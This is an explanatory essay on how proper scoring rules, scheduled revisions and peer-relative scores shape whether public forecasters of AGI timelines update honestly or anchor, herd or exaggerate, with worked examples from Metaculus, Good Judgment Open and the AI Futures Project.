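# How Scoring Rules and Scheduled Check-ins Affect Whether Public AI Forecasters Update Honestly

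## What it means to update a forecast in public

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. People ask most often when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can match top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, bloggers, expert panels and online crowds publish dates for its arrival and later change them. A public AI forecaster is any person, team or panel that publishes dated forecasts about AI under its own name or on a public platform. Its latest published number is its standing forecast, which counts as its view until it publishes a new one.

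The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a typical case. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the project, and his colleague Eli Lifland each publish a median arrival date for AGI, the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having arrived. In April 2026 both medians moved about a year and a half closer, which the team explained by saying that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The team also tentatively planned to publish an update every quarter, which gives them a revisit schedule, a rule or habit that fixes when a forecaster looks at a forecast again.

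Nobody can score those medians yet, but readers can compare them with last quarter's medians and with other forecasters'. Both comparisons give a forecaster some reason to publish a number other than the one they believe. A large change from last quarter can look like an admission of error. A number far from everyone else's is risky, but attractive to a forecaster who wants attention. The question is whether scores, scheduled check-ins and reputation push public AI forecasters towards honest updating, towards clinging to old numbers, or towards the consensus.

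### Sorting a revision

Forecasters update honestly when they change their belief as much as new evidence warrants and publish the result. They can fail by changing their belief too much or too little, or by publishing a number they don't believe. Anchoring is staying closer to one's own earlier forecast than the evidence warrants, whether from habit or to look consistent. Herding is moving closer to other people's forecasts than the information in them warrants. Exaggeration is publishing a forecast further from other people's than one's belief is, in order to stand out.

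Suppose a forecaster's published median is 2036. New results come out, and a fair reading of them, including whatever other forecasters seem to know, would put the median at 2032. The other forecasters cluster around 2030. Publishing 2032 is honest updating, and publishing 2031 because 2032 feels too far from the others is herding. Publishing 2034 is anchoring if the forecaster is reluctant to move away from 2036, but exaggeration if they believe 2032 and want to be known as a sceptic. If the others clustered around 2035, publishing 2034 could also be herding. Readers can't tell which of these happened because they see the old forecast, the new one and the cluster, but not the 2032 that a fair reading supports.

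When forecasters explain their reasons, readers can judge a little better whether an update was honest. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland lists his past medians with a reason for most of the changes. He attributes a move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. That is honest updating if those people knew things he did not, but herding if they merely sounded confident. Similarly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo set one input to his forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher whose judgement he respects. The same update concedes that its authors may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, which would be anchoring.

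The same public revision can look like honest updating or like following the crowd. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under 4% to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now inferred. An honest forecaster should make a big revision after a surprise that big. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, recorded many other people re-evaluating in the same days, and forecasters reacting to the same news look much like forecasters copying each other.

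Other observers thought the reaction was too strong or too late. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but concluded in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. His main complaint was that the report concerns how far AI is automating AI research and has no bearing on whether that automation leads to superintelligence. Two weeks before the project's revision, Todd (2026) had argued in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had been too slow for 18 months. On that view, the November jump could be a late correction of earlier anchoring.

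Comparing the size of one person's revision with another's also does little to show whether either updated honestly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect it late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. Fast benchmark progress should move the first group a good deal and the second hardly at all. The same person may also have reason to revise by different amounts on different questions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated soon but only moderately towards expecting runaway progress afterwards, and explained step by step why the report affected the two forecasts so differently.

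### Today's probability and tomorrow's

Honest updating has a standard that does not require knowing the right answer. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI by the end of 2030, and a major test result is due next month. If they see an even chance that the result will raise their figure to 40%, then the other possible results must lower it to 20% on average. If every result they can imagine would raise it, they should raise it now.

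Lewis (2022) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a sound forecast can trend steadily, because the rule requires only that future beliefs average out to the current forecast, whatever the shape of their distribution. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has said roughly the opposite in public, that a sound forecast must move up and down at random and a steady trend is a sign of a sluggish forecaster. Lewis's example is a forecaster who in January 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. If Macron really is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably favour him too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but the forecast goes up two times out of three.

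This matters most for forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing over time except that it has not arrived. The chance that it still has not arrived after *n* years is 0.9 to the power *n*, which reaches one half after about 6.6 years. The forecaster's median is therefore always about 6.6 years away.

| Start of year, AGI not yet here | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median arrival |
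|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% | mid-2032 |
| 2027 | 34% | mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 27% | mid-2034 |
| 2029 | 19% | mid-2035 |
| 2030 | 10% | mid-2036 |

Someone who published that right-hand column would seem to keep postponing AGI, even though they were updating perfectly. At the start of 2026, the forecaster expects a 10% chance that AGI arrives within the year, which would raise the 2030 figure to 100%, and a 90% chance that it does not, which would lower the figure to 34%. The weighted average is 41%, the same as today's figure. The likely small drop balances the small chance of a very large jump. This rule applies to probabilities and mean dates, but not to median dates.

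The example is only a partial defence, because the absence of AGI alone can only push a median later. It cannot explain a median that moves closer, as Kokotajlo's did between 2018 and 2022. But that shift need not reflect bias. Lewis notes that when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its average will usually move gradually towards the most likely outcome, with occasional jumps towards the tail. Steady drift in either direction is therefore weak evidence of bias, since sound forecasters also show it fairly often, though less often than forecasters who update too slowly. Lewis would check whether events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and whether later forecasts on the same question are more underconfident than the first. Both checks need a long record of settled questions.

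### Movement and certainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a statistical test. Their idea is that people should change their minds, on average, only as much as they learn. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares, and uncertainty by the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster whose probability goes from $p_0$ to $p_T$ over $T$ revisions, honest updating implies

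$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right].$$

A forecast's expected total movement, measured as the sum of its squared changes, equals the expected fall in its uncertainty, p(1 − p). Uncertainty is zero once a question resolves, so a forecast that starts at 20% should show an average movement of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the answer comes all at once, the forecast jumps to 100% one time in five, a movement of 0.64, and drops to zero four times in five, a movement of 0.04, which averages to 0.16. If the forecast passes through other values on the way, the movement along individual paths changes but the average does not.

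Too much movement suggests that forecasters over-react to new evidence or forget old evidence, while too little suggests under-reaction or confirmation bias, both closely related to anchoring. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random noise in the answers could explain the excess only if it were implausibly large. On the whole, then, these volunteers were not reluctant to change their forecasts. But the organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so the result does not show how a scoring rule would have affected them.

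The test has limits for AGI forecasts. A single record with little movement proves nothing. The constant-hazard forecaster who starts at 41% should show movement of about 0.24 on average, but only about 0.03 if AGI fails to arrive by the end of 2030, which the forecaster thinks 59% likely. A single record with a lot of movement can be strong evidence of unsound updating, because a sound forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a one-in-twenty chance of a total above about 2.07. To judge someone across questions, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a combined movement of at least 3. For questions starting at 20%, that takes about nineteen resolved questions, and few questions about AGI have resolved.

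Published dates are less useful than probabilities for judging whether a forecaster updates rationally. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of mean estimates, however erratic, is compatible with rational updating unless one also knows how uncertain the forecaster was. Median years have the same problem. Uncertainty can differ widely even within one team. In the August 2026 forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Moving the median by a year would be a large change of mind for Kokotajlo and a modest one for Lifland.

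The test also cannot detect some of the behaviour at issue here. A forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence can pass, because their beliefs look like those of a sound forecaster who never saw it. Likewise, someone who copies a well-behaved crowd every week will do as well on the test as the crowd does.

### Median and mode

A forecast can seem to change when the forecaster has only switched from giving its mode to giving its median. The mode is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and it can be well before the median. If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the mode is always the current year, because AGI can arrive first in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. At the start of 2026, that forecaster's mode is 2026 and their median is 2032. A reader who took the mode from one interview and the median from the next would mistakenly report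 a six-year delay.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but several newspapers overstated the change, as the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026. The newspapers compared the old mode with a new model's output for median inputs, and the model's default output at the time used Lifland's inputs rather than Kokotajlo's.

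Definitions can shift in the same way. The project's August 2026 update specified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had previously been unclear about this and had not all assumed the same thing. Readers can classify a revision as honest updating, anchoring or herding only if the old and new numbers forecast the same thing.

### When to look again

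A scoring rule and a schedule for revisiting forecasts are separate choices. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts with a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe, but it does not by itself set when they must make a new forecast. The AI Futures Project has a schedule for revisiting its AGI dates but does not score them. A tournament can score every answer while letting entrants update whenever they like.

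In practice, the timing of scheduled updates varies. The project's update for the second quarter of 2026 came out in mid-August because the team had been busy with other publications and changes to its model. Lifland and colleagues rushed out the next one in November because METR's findings seemed urgent.

The movement test gives no reason to prefer one reporting interval to another, since a sound forecaster's expected movement is the same whether they report weekly or yearly. The interval may matter for real forecasters, though. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, someone who checks every week and sees mostly weak evidence might move their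 forecast too much, while someone who checks twice a year and sees stronger accumulated evidence might move it too little.

The schedule also helps readers interpret an unchanged forecast. If a forecaster has promised to report every quarter and publishes the same median again, readers know that the forecaster reviewed it and decided not to change it. Without that promise, an unchanged median might mean that the forecaster reviewed it, or that they have not thought about it since last year.

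## Scoring one forecaster over the life of a question

The scoring rule determines whether a forecaster gains anything by publishing a new number. If the score is simply the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, people do best by claiming to be certain of whatever they think more likely. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of someone who believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six. Reporting 17% earns them 0.72 on average, but reporting 5% earns 0.80, and reporting 0% would earn 0.83.

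### Why honest reports score best

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the miss. A forecaster who reports a probability r loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so lower is better. If they believe p, they expect to lose

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pr + r². The term p(1 − p) is the measure of uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin used in their movement test. It is part of the forecaster's expected score whatever they report, because they don't know the answer. Only (r − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero only when r equals p. Any other report raises the expected score by (r − p)², and since lower Brier scores are better, the Brier score is proper.

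With the log score, the forecaster receives ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so higher is better. Their expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, so the log score is proper too. For small errors, misreporting lowers the expected score by about (r − p)² / [2p(1 − p)], which is the Brier penalty divided by twice the uncertainty. The same error therefore lowers the expected score far more when p is near 0% or 100%.

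Suppose one forecaster reports 20% while believing 35%, and another reports 1% while believing 5%. Under the Brier score, the first misreport adds 0.0225 to the forecaster's expected penalty and the second adds 0.0016, a fourteenth as much. Under the log score, they add 0.061 and 0.041. Metaculus says it uses log scores because they are more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%, and one of its main goals is to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

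Both rules reward honesty only on average. On Metaculus's scale, a forecaster who believes 80% but reports 99% gets +99 instead of +68 if the answer is Yes, and −564 instead of −132 if it is No. They should expect the exaggerated forecast to score higher four times out of five, but to average −34, compared with +28 for the honest one.

### The price of a stale forecast

The same formula gives the expected extra loss from leaving an old forecast in place. If a forecaster's standing forecast is 20% and their belief has moved to 35%, they expect to lose an extra 0.0225 per unit of time until they update. Reporting 35% would have an expected loss of 0.2275, so the old forecast makes their expected score about a tenth worse. Small gaps add little loss. If the belief had moved only half as far, to 27.5%, the extra loss would be 0.0056, a quarter as much.

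Revising costs something too: the time to read and think, the bother of writing it up, perhaps some embarrassment. Call this cost c, measured in points of score. Let T be the share of the question's life that remains, and d the gap between the standing forecast and the belief. If the forecaster expects no further change of mind, revising now saves d²T. It is worth doing only if that exceeds c, which means only if

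$$d>\sqrt{c/T}.$$

Smaller gaps fall inside an inaction band, where a forecaster who cares only about the score will leave the old number alone. The band widens as the question runs down because a correction has less time to pay for itself. If c is 0.0025, the band looks like this:

| Share of the question's life left | Smallest gap worth correcting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points |
| 50% | 7 points |
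| 25% | 10 points |
| 10% | 16 points |
| 4% | 25 points |

The forecaster who has moved from 20% to 35% should revise unless less than a ninth of the question's life remains.

These widths are minimums. If the belief keeps moving, a correction made today will soon be out of date, so it is better to wait for a bigger gap. Suppose the belief wanders at random with variance v per unit of time, and the deadline is far off. A forecaster who waits for a gap of size b reaches it after an average time of b²/v and loses an average of b⁴/(6v) while waiting. Including the loss of c from each revision, their average loss per unit of time is cv/b² + b²/6, which is smallest when b⁴ = 6cv. A question that starts at 40% has an expected total movement of 0.24, so v is 0.24 if the movement is spread evenly over the question's life. With c still at 0.0025, the best b is about 24 points, and the forecaster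 would revise roughly four times over that life. In the last few per cent of it, the best gap depends mainly on the widening shown in the table.

Inside the band, the forecaster is anchoring, even if they have no wish to look consistent. The two motives should produce different updates. A forecaster saving effort waits and then moves all the way to their belief, while one who wants to look consistent has reason to move only part of the way.

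Professional inflation forecasters do something similar. Baley and Turén (2024) found in *Lumpy Forecasts* that they seldom revise, but do so by a significant amount when they do. In their model, which the Barcelona School of Economics summarises in *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, beliefs move smoothly with each piece of news, but the published forecast jumps only when the belief leaves the inaction band. The simple band above fits the data only partly. If the band widens as the date of the inflation figure approaches, revisions should become rarer and larger. They do become rarer, but they also get smaller, perhaps because statisticians have already published most of the year's prices by then and little news remains.

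Scheduled check-ins can reduce c. A forecaster who has promised a quarterly review will spend the time on reading and thinking anyway, so all that remains of c is the burden of publishing a different number. If that is close to zero, so is the band, and even a two-point change is worth making. But if most of c was embarrassment, the schedule helps only to the extent that regular revisions make each one less awkward.

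### One moment or every moment

All this assumes that a stale forecast keeps lowering the forecaster's score for as long as it stands. Metaculus does this by scoring people at every instant from a question's opening date to its scheduled closing date and averaging the results. A forecast counts until its author replaces it, and the time before a first forecast counts as zero. In the FAQ's example, a question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. On Metaculus's Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, the five days bring 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

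Metaculus averages scores over time to give people a reason to update, because it wants accurate forecasts in real time. It also argued in an earlier announcement, *New scoring system*, that players should earn more for being right early and for longer than for predicting at the last minute. It conceded that, as a result, a last-minute forecast now had very little effect on anyone's score.

The drawback, which Metaculus also acknowledges, is that a forecaster with good judgement but no time to revisit their forecasts can get a poor score, even if they haven't missed any news. The constant-hazard forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2030, for example, should fall from 41% to 10% in four years if nothing happens. If their published forecast is still 41% at the start of 2030, it is 31 points too high and loses them about 0.096 per unit of time, four times as much as the gap between 20% and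 35%. A time-averaged score for such a question therefore partly measures how regularly people update their forecasts.

Scoring only the forecast standing at one announced moment removes this problem, but it also removes the incentive to update. Metaculus calls these spot scores. An outdated forecast does not hurt the score if it is replaced by the chosen moment, and later revisions do not improve it, so the best plan is to think hard once, just before that moment. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that would count either each person's last forecast from the opening days, when the platform hides the crowd's forecast, or the forecast standing a tenth of the way through the question. Either version would reward judgement without requiring anyone to follow the news. An organiser could restore the incentive to update by drawing the scoring moment at random and keeping it secret, because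 the expected score at a random instant is the time average.

If a team publishes AGI dates every quarter, scoring only those scheduled forecasts would reward careful work once a quarter. Averaging the score over time would also reward the team for updating early when something surprising happens between scheduled forecasts.

### Questions that can end early

A question about whether something will happen by a given date, such as "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2040?", can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. Averaging a forecaster's scores over the days the question was actually open is the natural method, but it makes the score improper because of this asymmetry.

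Suppose a question runs for two equal periods. The chance of a Yes at the end of the first period is 20%. If that does not happen, the chance of a Yes at the end of the second is 25%. The overall chance of Yes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, so an honest forecaster starts at 40%. Now let the average stop at resolution. If Yes comes early, the first period is the whole of the question's life, and the first report r carries full weight. If not, it carries half. The part of the expected loss that depends on r is

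$$0.2(1-r)^2+0.8\cdot\tfrac12\left[0.25(1-r)^2+0.75r^2\right]=0.3(1-r)^2+0.3r^2,$$

which is smallest at r = 50%. If the organiser fixes the weights in advance, so that the first period always counts for half, the expected loss is ½[0.4(1 − r)² + 0.6r²], which is smallest at 40%. The best second report is 25% under both methods. A forecaster who follows the improper score will therefore seem to fall from 50% to 25% when their belief fell from 40% to 25%.

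The distortion grows when a question has more chances to end early. Suppose the forecaster with the constant 10% chance of AGI each year reports once a year, receives a Brier score, and would see AGI arrive only at the end of a year.

| Start of year, AGI not yet here | Honest chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Best report if the average stops at resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% | 63% |
| 2027 | 34% | 47% |
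| 2028 | 27% | 33% |
| 2029 | 19% | 21% |
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |

The forecaster never changed their view of how likely AGI is in any given year, but a reader following the right-hand column would think they had started out firmly believing in early AGI and quickly lost confidence.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving each day a fixed weight in the average. If a question resolves early, the days between the resolution and the scheduled close count as zero. The FAQ's example is a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the average stopped at resolution, a forecaster could benefit by predicting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve Yes, and lowering the number later. But fixed weights also give small scores to people who were right about an early Yes, and the FAQ has an entry for users who wonder why.

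Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, had fallen into the trap. Its rule averaged a forecaster's Brier scores up to resolution and multiplied the result by the share of that time in which they had a forecast standing. In the proof, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a one-year question and will otherwise not happen at all. The forecaster reports r for two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, r carries full weight; if not, it carries 2/52 of the weight. The expected loss is

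$$0.1(1-r)^2+0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}r^2,$$

which is smallest at r = 74%. Someone who believes 10% should report 74%. More extreme cases are possible. For a 1% event that can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen print a best report of 99.86%. That figure comes from a slip, since their own formula gives about 88%, but 88% is bad enough.

Sempere and Lawsen also looked for the effect in practice. When the site asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021, the crowd's probability started too high, which is roughly what the flaw would cause. They doubt that anyone did this on purpose. People may learn the habit from their scores, or forecasters who have it may rise in the rankings. But this is only one question, and a crowd can overestimate the chance of a resignation for other reasons.

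Their remedy, which Metaculus uses, is to give the forecaster's score n% of its usual weight if the question resolves n% of the way to its deadline. This makes each day a separate question with a fixed weight. The Brier score is proper for each day, so the sum is proper too.

Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem and that the platform its professional forecasters use has a proper rule. The paper describes the public site's rule as of 2021 and reports no change to the site. On any platform, a forecaster can check for the flaw by finding out whether scores are averaged up to the day the question resolves or up to its scheduled close.

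### Paying people to look for evidence

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report what they believe, but perhaps not enough reason to find out more. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with probability p expects a loss of p(1 − p). By the movement identity, new evidence reduces that loss on average by the expected square of the change in their belief. If a forecaster expects a month of reading to move their probability by about 5 points in either direction, the reading lowers their expected loss by about 0.0025 for as long as the updated forecast stands.

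*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) compares how well different proper rules reward this kind of work. Its forecaster has to predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and can flip it as many times as they like today at a fixed cost per flip. The paper defines an "incentivization index", which measures how strongly a rule rewards a precise estimate. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), takes the problem further and includes fairly simple polynomial rules whose index is close to the best possible.

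In the coin example, the Brier and log scores also reward further flips differently. After n flips, one more flip improves the expected Brier score by roughly p(1 − p)/n². A forecaster who thinks heads has a 5% chance therefore gains about a fifth as much from another flip as one who thinks it has a 50% chance. Under the log score, the gain is roughly 1/(2n²) whatever the probability. The log score thus gives someone forecasting an unlikely event a much stronger reason to keep gathering evidence than the Brier score does.

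*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) looks for the rule that gives the largest worst-case reward for new evidence while capping the expected payment. The best rule depends on what the forecaster might learn. The log score is best when the forecaster updates on repeated trials such as coin flips. The quadratic score, another form of the Brier score, is best for a broad class of estimates that converge as samples accumulate. Chen and Yu build on work by Hartline and colleagues, who capped every actual payment instead. That cap excludes the log score, which can fall without limit. Hartline and colleagues found that the quadratic score came within a constant factor of the best rule.

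If the organiser knows exactly what evidence is available, Chen and Yu's best rule is quite different. For a yes-or-no question, it lets the forecaster bet on Yes or No at the odds of the starting forecast. From a starting forecast of 20%, a bet on Yes gains 1 if the answer is Yes and loses 0.25 if it is No, while a bet on No gains 1 if the answer is No and loses 4 if it is Yes. This gives the forecaster the strongest possible reason to find out whether the probability should go up or down, but no reason to report how far, because 25% and 90% lead to the same bet. The rule therefore suits an organiser who wants forecasters to notice news, but not one who wants exact revised probabilities.

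Forecasters can also skip a question altogether. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is below one half, should protect that average by skipping every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, that means skipping everything between 20% and 80%. An AGI question at 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24 at best, so a forecaster with that average is better off skipping it.

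Adding up scores instead of averaging them has the opposite fault. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that Metaculus's points system at the time was proper but gave people the wrong incentives for entering and working on questions. A person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than one who spent an hour on a single question. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that more predictions make the platform more useful. In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with scores that included one for people who work hard on fewer questions.

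### Experts who publish more than once

Forecasters who are rewarded for moving the public forecast have more to consider if they will forecast again later. In many prediction markets, a trader replaces the current public probability with their own and receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores once the answer is known. For a trader who forecasts only once, this reward is proper if the underlying score is proper. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example of what can go wrong when a trader forecasts twice.

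The public wants to know a number x. Every clue about it equals either x + ε or x − ε, with equal chances, where ε is an unknown error. One clue does not reveal x, but the average of two different clues is exactly x. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and everyone learns x on Wednesday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue will differ from theirs, in which case the public can work out x and the expert can earn no further reward. If the expert keeps quiet, they will hold three clues by Tuesday, and there is a 75% chance that at least two of them differ and reveal x. Under the log score, an expert who wants the highest total reward should not tell the truth on Sunday.

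The general form of this problem is a game in which Alice predicts, then Bob, then Alice again. Ban proves that Alice earns the most by making the first prediction that minimizes Bob's expected reward, so honesty is her best policy only if her honest prediction does this. When the players' information follows a normal distribution, the log score leads Alice to predict honestly right away unless her information and Bob's are too strongly correlated. If they are equally well informed and share no prior knowledge, she is honest as long as the correlation is at least −0.5. With the quadratic score, she never predicts honestly right away.

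Ban proposes rewarding later predictions less. If the discount is steep enough, Alice gains more by speaking at once than by saving her information. For normally distributed information, he shows that this works unless her information and Bob's are perfectly correlated. Two other remedies also make people truthful but have drawbacks. Rewarding everyone according to the final forecast gives nobody a reason to hurry and lets people with nothing to contribute collect the same reward. Giving each expert only their lowest score as a reward makes them speak once and then stay silent about anything they learn later.

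Experts don't always have a reason to hold back. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, studied an expert who gets a slightly better signal than the public in every period, where each period's news can't be predicted from the last. Under the log score, this expert does best by always telling the truth and publishing a new prediction whenever a new signal arrives. Holding back helps an expert when, as in the Sunday example, the public's next clue would complete the expert's own.

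Forecasters scored only on their own accuracy, as with Metaculus's Baseline score, have no reason to keep a revision secret, and with time-averaging they lose points for each day they delay it. But people who want credit for changing other people's minds are tempted to wait. An AI researcher with unpublished test results, who expects someone else to release complementary results next month, is in Alice's position. A single forecaster can also be paid for describing how their belief will develop. Chambers and Lambert (2019) designed such payments, for both discrete and continuous time, so that a forecaster does best by reporting at the start what they expect to learn and then reporting new information as it arrives.

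### Late scores, and forecasts that change the outcome

All these calculations treat a point of score as worth the same whenever it arrives, but on AGI questions it may not arrive for ten years. A forecaster who values a point in ten years at a quarter of a point now will tolerate a gap twice as wide before revising, because the saving in the inaction formula shrinks to a quarter while the attention needed to revise stays the same.

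Impatience also biases the reported probability, and fixed weights don't help. A question can resolve Yes early but resolves No only at the deadline, so an impatient forecaster cares more about being right if the answer is Yes. Someone who believes 40% but counts a loss at the deadline for only half as much does best by reporting 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the CSET-Foretell platform who reasoned similarly about antitrust lawsuits against large technology companies. A Yes would bring a lot of points, but a No was about five years away, and "likely, I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

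Forecasters can be scored before the event resolves. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski proposes grading each probability immediately against a stand-in for the outcome. In tests on data from a large geopolitical tournament, this did about as well as ordinary proper rules when there were few questions. But the score is only as good as the stand-in. If the stand-in is the crowd's forecast, a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd will lose points even when the crowd is wrong. Markets can also reward forecasters early, since a trader can sell at a profit long before the end if the price moves their way. According to *Mantic Monday*, this works only if information arrives gradually, and prediction markets will probably lose much of their reliability beyond a few decades.

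The proofs of properness also assume that the forecast has no effect on the outcome, which is a safe assumption for the weather. But a widely read forecast that AGI is close might attract investment that brings it closer, or regulation that delays it. If the chance of the event depends on the published number r, so that p becomes p(r), the expected Brier loss is (r − p(r))² + p(r)(1 − p(r)). The forecaster's choice of r now affects both terms, and the forecaster can lower the second by publishing a number that pushes p(r) towards 0 or 1.

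Suppose the chance of the event is 30% plus a fifth of the probability the forecaster publishes. The only correct forecast is 37.5%, because it equals the chance that results from publishing it. But a forecast of 33% has the lowest expected loss, because it makes the event slightly less likely and therefore easier to predict. The distortion is small here because the forecaster's influence is modest, and a single AI forecaster probably has much less influence.

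Sometimes no correct forecast exists because the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 cases. A high forecast then prevents the cases, and a low one allows them. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast, which gives one probability if the government acts and another if it does not. But Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scoring rules do not, in general, make correct conditional forecasts the best choice, because the forecaster may gain by steering the government towards the case that is easier to predict. They describe two solutions. One applies where the forecast affects the outcome only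 through the decision it informs. The other replaces the usual score with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the probabilities it brought about.

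## Scores and prizes that depend on other forecasters

Public forecasting platforms compare forecasters with one another, and how they do it affects whether people report honestly. An organiser can subtract other people's scores from a forecaster's own without changing that forecaster's best report, but a prize for the top score gives forecasters a reason to publish numbers they don't believe.

### Subtracting other people's scores

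Metaculus computes a Peer score by taking a forecaster's log score, subtracting the average log score of everyone else on the question, and multiplying by 100. If S is a proper score, x the outcome and r the reports, forecaster i expects

$$E[S(r_i,x)]-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}E[S(r_j,x)].$$

Subtracting other forecasters' scores from a forecaster's own doesn't change which report is best, because the forecaster's report affects only their own score. Suppose everyone else reports 60% and one forecaster believes 70%. Reporting 70% scores +15 if the answer is Yes and −29 if it is No, which averages +2.2 given the forecaster's belief. Reporting 80% scores +29 or −69, which averages −0.7. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) uses the same subtraction to design payments that reward better forecasters and keep everyone truthful.

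Subtracting other forecasters' scores from a forecaster's own keeps honest reporting the best strategy even if the others know more, but multiplying by their reports may not. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster whose score is multiplied by a rival's reported probability. If the rival always knows the answer, they report 0% whenever it is No, and the forecaster gets zero. The forecaster's own report therefore counts only when the answer is Yes, so they should report 100% whatever they believe.

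Forecasters can still affect the subtracted term by what they tell other people. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so anyone who explains their reasoning well enough to improve the other forecasts lowers their own score. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with blank comments. After the first round of Forecasting AI Progress, a Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster commented less over time after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Nine of the top ten had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. This hurts readers, who need a forecaster's reasons to tell an honest update from herding.

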